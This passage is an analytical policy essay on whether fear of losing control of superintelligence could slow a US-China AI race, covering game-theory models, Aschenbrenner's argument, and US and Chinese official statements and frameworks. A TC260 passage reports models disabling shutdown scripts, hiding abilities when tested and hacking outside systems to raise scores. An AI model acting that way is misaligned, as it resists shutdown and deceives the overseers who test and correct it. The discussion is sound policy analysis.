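Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control and concludes that the US should race harder. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead when the work became dangerous, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power from improving capabilities to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but he expects the US would rush through if its lead were only two months.

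He also calls the hope that shared fear will produce an agreement "fanciful". He says governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could leave them behind forever. The arms control treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. A ban on superintelligence would be more like cutting arsenals to nearly zero, where one secret crash program could overwhelm everyone else.

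This objection is serious because strong fear and a strong temptation to cheat can go together. Whether the temptation defeats an agreement depends largely on whether cheating would be visible. Katzke and Futerman think it would be, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about AI arms control in general. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to military and commercial secrets. A giant dedicated project would be easier to spot than the mixed military and civilian AI they describe. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers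 build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors would then have much less to look for.

The Roussel model supports half of Aschenbrenner's case. A leader pauses more readily than a country in a close race, and will pause alone at a much lower C. But the leader's caution gives the laggard an opening, which the laggard takes over a wide range of C. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win. The US would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. In the model, such a promise lowers W. If it cut W from 1 to 0.5, a laggard trailing by 0.2 would join a mutual pause once C passed 1.3 instead of 3.6. But China would have to believe the promise, which the US would make just before becoming strong enough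 to break it without consequences.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would get that far. It assumes that China would let the US pull decisively ahead without starting a preventive war, and that American leaders would then use their lead to work on safety, though having a lead would not oblige them to. Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the essential algorithms, or even a finished system, and such a theft would eliminate the extra time the US had gained.

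If a country must race to get a lead, the plan also begins by creating the close, hurried contest that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, some Americans used the slogan "Better dead than Red" to say that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might reason the same way about AI. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

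Aschenbrenner gives one reason why defeat might seem that bad. Every past dictatorship has been vulnerable to coups and uprisings, but a ruler with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey. In that case, the losers could not expect to outlast the regime.

Chinese leaders could reach a similar conclusion from American writings. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which proposed that democracies use AI to gain lasting military superiority and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party, which has studied that collapse closely, is unlikely to find the phrase reassuring.

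Suppose that leaders, like those in Katzke and Futerman's example, think defeat no better than loss of control. They value both at 0, and both victory and the status quo at 1. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Against a rival that is certain to build, these leaders will race as long as they have any chance at all of controlling the result, because holding back guarantees defeat. If they are unsure about the rival, and p is the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, they hold back only when their trust is greater than

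(1 − p)/(1 + p).

Leaders who see a 20 percent chance of losing control of their AI will hold back only if they are at least 67 percent sure that the rival will too. Even at a 50 percent chance, they have to be 33 percent sure. If they were certain of the rival's restraint, a 1 percent risk would be enough to stop them, because nobody would be about to defeat them.

The slogan also treats conquest and extinction as equally bad. A conquered people survive and may one day recover their freedom, whereas extinction is permanent and kills the conquerors too. The difference may seem smaller to the rulers making the decision, who would lose power either way, than to the people they govern. It also shrinks if Aschenbrenner is right that an AI dictatorship could last forever, but even permanent subjection is not obviously as bad as everyone's death.

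Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that when several powers each take the gamble, they are playing a kind of global Russian roulette. If four countries each built a superintelligence with an independent 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 48 percent. A leader who found 15 percent acceptable might not accept 48 percent, but would have no control over the other three attempts.

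### Leaders who doubt the prize or the danger

Fear of superintelligence cannot restrain a leader who does not believe in it. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls the usual definition of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human capabilities, "more of a placeholder than a definition". He argues that if analysts may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no defenses, and useful discussion of policy stops. He prefers to ask what such a system could not do.

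Fearon thinks advanced AI probably could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment, without being able to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, randomize its movements, or hide bombs inside the attacker's own country. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy notices. Fearon argues that the enemy would have many ways to respond, including some that need no advanced AI. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet he thinks its nuclear weapons already make it quite secure against invasion.

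A leader who doubted that superintelligence could bring dominance would see less reason to race. In the RAND example, lowering the winner's payoff from 10 to 4 cuts the gain from accelerating from 1.6 to 0.4, so even a mild fear would create a coordination game. The leader most open to restraint would have this doubt but still worry that superintelligence might escape control. The two views are compatible, since an escaped system could do terrible harm without being able to destroy every submarine. However, the prize and the danger both assume extraordinarily capable AI, and someone who finds one far-fetched will often dismiss the other. Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency.

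For leaders who do expect godlike AI, he reaches a conclusion close to Katzke and Futerman's. He writes that racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them.

A leader who thinks superintelligence is impossible will probably keep competing in ordinary AI for money and military advantages. But if AI systems take over AI research, a government might build superintelligence while believing it was only improving its industry. It would never face the decision that fear is supposed to influence, which is whether to build superintelligence at all.

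Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has since become a real danger. The lack of a clear definition of superintelligence is therefore a poor reason to ignore it, though the comparison does not show that superintelligence is coming.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, his doubts will calm the race only if leaders on both sides share them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whatever the technical facts. Chinese leaders might expect a disarming strike, and race or attack to prevent it, even if the American president thought such a strike was unrealistic.

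## What American leaders say and do about losing control of AI

American officials who warn about AI usually have terrorists, hackers or China in mind. In the autumn of 2026, some also began to talk about AI agents that escape their operators. Members of Congress have been blunter than the executive branch, where hardly anyone has said that a superintelligence could defeat the country that built it, and the official who came closest had already left office.

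### The Biden administration

Joe Biden's administration paid some attention to AI that might act against its operators. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government how they tested very large models, and its definition of a model that warranted scrutiny included one that could use deception to evade human control. On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Only the last two checks bear on loss of control. Neither document describes a machine that defeats the United States, and much of the memorandum is about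 keeping the American lead in AI.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went further a year after leaving the White House. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026), he imagines a powerful misaligned system "threatening grievous harm to humanity". He lists this danger last, "looking further ahead", after terrorists with AI-designed weapons, accidental military escalation and a market crash. He wants Washington and Beijing to talk about it but does not propose that either slow down, and he defends his own work in office to keep the US ahead.

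That work rested on a different belief, that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever had it first dominate for good. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that these ideas spread through Washington's policy circles while senior Biden officials grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The administration had already begun to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces those controls partly to Sullivan, who had listed advanced computing among the technologies that mattered most to national security.

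There was some fear of misaligned AI in the Biden White House, but the considerable winner-take-all thinking there had a larger effect on policy. Chip controls could in principle serve both safety and the goal of winning, since a country with a long lead has time to be careful. But Biden's officials never announced a plan to use the lead to improve safety, and companies remained free to develop AI as fast as they liked.

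### Trump and his cabinet

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His clearest statements about losing control came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development. He first responded at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, where he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day, September 14, he spent much of his time online calling AI risk a hoax (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

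*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) quotes one of that day's posts, in which Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He is talking about control over firms. He may well be right that a president can force an AI executive to obey, but the threat of prosecution would have no effect on an escaped superintelligence. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also treated control as a matter of what people choose to do, replying to Altman and Amodei that they could set the pace of AI without new regulation.

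Trump's use of the word "hoax" is weak evidence of what he privately believes. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, he was quarreling with Amodei, and politicians often deny in public what they worry about in private. By December 4 he was willing to say that the technology might be "too super". Still, he has not publicly expressed the self-defeat belief, and in September he denied a much weaker claim.

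In a CNBC interview on May 14, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said the two governments would agree on practices to keep "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the US to stay ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On June 23, he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to a fuller account of the speech by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网 2026, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*), Bessent ranked this risk above public worries about safety and jobs, and argued that China was willing to discuss AI only because the US was leading.

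By the autumn Bessent was using broader terms. On September 16 he said the US was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks", which Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasted with the administration's flat rejection of any slowdown. Four days later, after meeting China's vice premier in New York, he spoke of "common threats", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. Both phrases were vague, but in an interview on *The Axios Show* published on October 3, he said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents as well as non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

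On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. These are the clearest statements from Trump's cabinet about AI that acts against its operators. They fit the fear of a single incident, which an operator can contain and repair, much better than the fear of defeat by a superintelligence. In October, Bessent summed up American policy as "safe acceleration", and International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he complained of AI "alarmism" the same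 day.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has spoken more about misuse than about loss of control, as in his September speech to the Security Council. Three weeks earlier, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, he had introduced the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would reserve new regulation for novel problems. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggests in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that this wording leaves room to regulate AI that escapes control. It does, but it would also allow regulation of many other things, and Kratsios was arguing for less regulation.

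The 2025 AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers poorly understand how frontier models work internally, and it recommends a military research program on interpretability and control. It reasons that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. A military that only wanted reliable weapons would have the same reason to support this research. The plan treats poor control as an obstacle to using AI and never as a reason not to build it.

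### Congress

Some members of Congress have come much closer to the self-defeat belief. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's own, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her question includes the belief's essential point, that the country responsible would be among the victims.

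In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before deployment. The program would test for dangers including a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines to include systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend or that subvert attempts to shut them down. This is close to what researchers mean by misalignment. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed going further and banning superintelligence.

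Tests and bans have different implications for the race. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company whose system passed could carry on, so a senator who wants the US to win might still support it. The ban makes sense mainly to someone who thinks no one can safely build superintelligence yet, and its sponsors still need to address what China would do. Sanders has tried to do so by calling for international cooperation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

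Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms may help the bills' sponsors, although voters who want less AI often have reasons other than fear of losing control of it. 观察者网 notes that Americans who oppose data centers worry about jobs, safety, water and electricity prices. Congress might slow American AI considerably in response to those voters, even if none of its members feared superintelligence, and Beijing could easily mistake the slowdown for restraint motivated by that fear.

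### "The Chinese won't pause"

At a public event on September 8, 2026, Bessent explained why the US would not stop: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game equally well.

In the RAND example, the US does better by racing if China races, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The two games differ only in what the US would do if China held back, a case Bessent did not discuss. His remark also doesn't show how much he fears AI, because in this example a government that is certain its rival will race has a reason to race however afraid it is.

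Bessent's word "because" is slight evidence for the coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the US would race whatever China did, so China's intentions would not be the real reason. The Center for American Progress similarly observes that Bessent's objection assumed China would not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But blaming Beijing is also convenient for an official who does not want to pause. Vice President JD Vance had been more tentative in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI.

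A third possibility is that the US prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, which game theorists call deadlock. Suppose American leaders think they would win a careful race half the time but an all-out race 70 percent of the time, because they have more chips and money. If the shared cost of acceleration in the RAND example is 1, a mutual race is worth 6.6 to them and mutual restraint only 6, so they would turn down a Chinese offer to pause even if they trusted it completely. Much of what the administration says fits this case. Sedensky reports that Trump objects to slowing down because it would help China catch up, and in his June speech Bessent treated the lead as something to keep. Mutual restraint would become the better outcome again if American leaders feared acceleration enough to put its cost above 1.6, so deadlock is also a sign that the fear is weak.

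Washington's response to a Chinese offer of a pause that inspectors could verify would be the best further evidence of whether the United States is in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. A government in deadlock would refuse. One in a prisoner's dilemma would want the agreement but be tempted to cheat, so it might demand intrusive inspections in China while resisting them at home. In a coordination game, it would mainly want to see what China was doing and would have little reason to hide its own laboratories. Washington could also make the first offer, promising to halt certain training runs for as long as China did. If officials thought such an offer worth making, they would presumably be funding research on how to verify it.

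Private records would also help, especially any estimate by the president's advisers of how likely a loss of control is and how much American restraint would reduce that risk. The American response to signs of Chinese restraint would help too. If intelligence agencies reported that Chinese laboratories had stopped training larger models, a government in a coordination game would slow down as well, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would see a chance to get further ahead.

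On *The Axios Show*, Bessent told companies that feared losing control to slow down, and the published answer includes no condition about China. Taken literally, this means that a sufficiently dangerous project is not worth continuing even against a racing rival. But he may just have been telling executives to stop complaining, and he added that responsibility lay with the people at the labs.

### What the government has done

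In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign of how far the race narrative had spread. The recommendation responds to the fear of coming second. The US has not set up such a government project, and private companies still build the leading American systems.

On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare* calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center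 for American Progress describes it in nearly the same words and adds that the system is secret.

These are substantial interventions by a president who says AI needs no guardrails. They seem to be motivated by a fear of misuse. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, although the Commerce Department may have chosen them because they were quick. Checks before release also come late for preventing loss of control, because a superintelligence could escape during training or internal use. The administration has not published the framework, so it is unknown whether the examiners look for signs of misalignment.

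The system has a large gap even as protection against misuse, because it exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The administration has taken no other action against these models after American technology companies objected. Yet Bessent said in his October interview, according to Brown, that such models offer 80 or 90 percent of the power of American ones "without guardrails". Domestic business interests evidently weigh heavily against this fear as well.

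The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, comes closer to addressing the problem of runaway systems. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Auditors working inside a company could notice trouble well before release. The accord therefore addresses fears of incidents and, to a lesser extent, of unruly companies, but it does not limit how capable a system those companies may build. A firmer Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI companies from January 2028.

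Chip sales to China are the hardest of these policies to reconcile with fear of superintelligence. The administration keeps strict controls on the most advanced AI chips but has made what 观察者网 calls a rare exemption for Nvidia's H200. Someone who expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world, or to defeat its own builder, would not want to sell the main rival chips for building one.

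The sales make more sense if officials doubt that superintelligence is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defines winning the race as getting the world to run on American technology, and argues that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. Officials who see AI this way, as an export industry with military uses, have less reason to rush toward superintelligence, but also little reason to negotiate about it.

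### Who built the race?

Bessent's remark depends on a belief about China. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, argues that American companies did much to create that belief, and one of the four also made the case in Transformer. American alarm began in 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology executives soon found this alarm useful. In 2018, when senators questioned him about a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Defense contractors used the same threat to win larger budgets, and opponents of a 2024 California safety bill told residents that the bill would let China take the lead.

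In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's submission for the 2025 Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. The people in charge often come from the same industry. Kratsios, for example, was a managing director at Scale AI. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

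Officials and policy researchers also contributed to the race narrative, some from conviction. Triolo argues that specialists first proposed controlling computing power to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and that Washington then narrowed the goal to holding back China. Many of these specialists worked at institutes whose funders were worried about catastrophic AI. One of those funders, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses, so funding motivated by AI safety has helped pay for both the race narrative and its criticism. Amodei's position has shifted similarly. In 2017 he warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025, Triolo writes, he had become a firm advocate of winning it.

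Chinese competition is a real threat, even if companies can profit from it. China intends to lead in AI, its best models are not far behind, and even when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps as saying that the two governments "have both professed the value of AI for global competition". Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author concedes that some who urge a race have legitimate concerns.

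The case for racing depends on the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, however, and competition in AI products and weapons does not establish that. China's main national plan for AI in industry does not mention AGI, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who say that China won't pause may be wrong to assume that it is in this race.

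The mistaken belief that China is racing could still become true. An American government that expects China to race will race itself, whether the expectation came from an intelligence report or an advertisement. Chinese officials can read American documents, and they may race in response. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

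## What Chinese leaders say and do about losing control of AI

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump's cabinet does. President Xi Jinping has used the phrase in a public speech, and since 2024 a government standards committee has warned that future AI might compete with humans for control. But no Chinese leader has said publicly that a superintelligence built by China could defeat China, or that China should therefore not build one. The government wants AI in every industry, and at least one large Chinese company says it is working toward superintelligence.

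### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), which people also use for a skidding car or a lost temper. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that it has many definitions in Chinese discussions of AI, according to the Center for American Progress. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition. Its author, the law professor Li Qiang (not the Chinese premier of the same name), proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to pursue the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. A chatbot that invents a court case arguably meets the first condition, but only the second describes a machine that people can no longer stop.

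The glossary also lists narrower uses of "loss of control." "Behavioral" loss of control means that an AI agent leaves its set course, with unpredictable physical results. Loss of control over weapons knowledge means that terrorists learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which is a fear of misuse. Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps plan its operations, but it has "effective control" only if it directly orders particular acts. By analogy, a company running a thousand AI agents might have overall control of them without effective control of each agent's actions.

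*Kekong* (可控), or "controllable", is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who promises "secure and controllable" AI may therefore be talking about Chinese chips or politically compliant chatbots, not about preventing AI from resisting being switched off.

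### What officials have said

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted to prevent autonomous machines from killing people. A stop button is for ending a single incident, but Zhang wanted countries to make sure they kept one, so he may also have been thinking about losing the ability to stop AI. His words appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

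The memo's other quotations from senior officials are vaguer, and neither is evidence that the speaker feared losing control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition among countries a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He blamed the race, as someone in a coordination game might, but did not say what harm it would cause. In his July 2025 statement, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" without mentioning any particular danger.

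On July 17, 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi 2026). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, though he had raised it about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. MIRI summarizes the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is somewhat stronger than what Xi said. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, both to prevent malicious use and to keep AI "always under human control". These measures would apply to criminals and reckless companies as well as to a runaway AI agent.

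Xi's speech has hints of a larger worry. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. In the Chinese text, printed with a closer translation in Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, he asks how humans are to get along with machines "when machines begin to think", though this suggests that he expects people to live alongside them. Zhang had used the image of a runaway horse, but Xi spoke of a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. Arcesati contrasts this with the Western debate about extinction.

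Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in September 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. These models are known for their skill at hacking, so the obvious fear is that someone will use them against China. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, quotes another part of Chen's article, which calls for more legal responsibility for AI companies and punishment for people who steal data or spread harmful information with AI. Chen's article is therefore mostly about information, dangerous tools and unruly firms, as one would expect from a minister of state security.

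### The safety frameworks

The most explicit Chinese warnings come from well below the leadership. TC260, a technical committee that drafts cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first edition said that no one could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) found this scenario among many other risks, such as misuse.

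The 2025 edition added that AI might make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence before it began to gather resources and power. The committee also adopted a new principle of preventing loss of control that threatens "the survival and development of humanity". An expert commentary on the regulator's website described AI "breaking loose". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in how China governs AI.

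This is the closest that Chinese government texts come to the self-defeat belief. An AI that competed with humanity for control would also compete with the country that built it, and the sudden leap resembles the jump in capabilities that Katzke and Futerman think would make a superintelligence hard to govern. But the committee did not conclude that nobody should build such an AI. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework recommends leaving final decisions to humans at critical stages and installing circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These precautions would work well against a faulty agent, but a system that had already copied itself elsewhere could evade them.

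The third edition appeared on September 14, 2026, after a summer of incidents. Research institutes and companies helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch closely whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last example matches the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company.

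The committee also writes that developers may align models poorly during training, so the models fail to learn safety rules. Two months earlier, Arcesati had found it unclear whether Chinese leaders worried about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. The technical experts evidently do worry about it, but this does not show that their worry has reached Xi.

The incidents seem to have made officials' fear more concrete and perhaps narrower. The principle on loss of control, which was about threats to human survival in 2025, is mainly about misbehaving agents in 2026. Human survival now appears in a different principle, which lists it with national security and the public interest as things regulators should protect. The 2026 framework says more about how control fails than its two predecessors did. But it also calls innovation the "first priority" and tells regulators to be tolerant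 toward research and development, so it gives companies no reason to think Beijing wants them to stop developing AI.

### Do the frameworks bind anyone?

Sheehan and Singer, who study China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compare the 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework to a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, the standards committee TC260 published a draft roadmap of the technical standards for carrying it out. By October 2025, standards for labeling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after the second edition appeared, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks.

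Content labels were an easy first step, and they also suited the censors. Sheehan and Singer note that most of China's binding AI rules have been driven by control of politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Labeling a video has little effect on a company's research, whereas a binding test for loss of control might delay its best model. None of the finished standards Sheehan and Singer describe requires such a test.

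The 2025 framework recommends that developers regularly test whether a model might escape control. The English version that Tsinghua CISS prints says developers "will be required" to do so, which readers could easily mistake for a legal requirement. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and says only that developers conduct such tests.

The guidelines on AI agents that the internet regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 are more practical. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and direct developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But outside safety assessments are optional for developers, according to The Straits Times. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China was accelerating research into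 broader AI legislation, which suggests that a law is still some way off.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has grown cautious about new binding law since it issued its rules on generative AI, and that uses the yearly frameworks to keep its influence. China still regulates AI more heavily than Washington does in some respects, and has had a register of algorithms since 2022. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, a contributor to DigiChina, says that China places only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general systems from which a superintelligence would most likely come.

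### China's answer to an AI safety institute

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. CnAISDA did not test models itself. Some of its members did, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

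The network's experts are well connected. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Several of its experts have warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Singer and colleagues find it credible that the government supports the network, but could not establish the exact relationship. One surprising member is an industry ministry center that focuses broadly on industrial development and has little connection to AI. It may be there to balance the safety experts.

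China's leaders benefit from CnAISDA whether or not they share these fears, because having a safety institute gives China a seat at meetings of such institutes. Singer and colleagues think the wish to take part is probably the main reason the government supports it. They also saw signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the group might be influencing him, and proposed the Shanghai conference that July as an early test of whether leaders would take up frontier AI safety and make concrete commitments. In the lines MIRI quotes from that conference, Li Qiang asked for a global framework. A year later, Xi used the experts' phrase "loss of control". That is some evidence of influence on how leaders talk, but CnAISDA has no power to stop a Chinese company from training or releasing a model.

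### What China is building

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 treats AI adoption as a main strategy for growth. Local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent, and officials urge factories to digitize, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Xi told the Shanghai conference that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth at least a trillion yuan (about $140 billion). Safety research has received far less attention. Corvino and Li wrote in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) that Beijing had yet to make major state investments in it.

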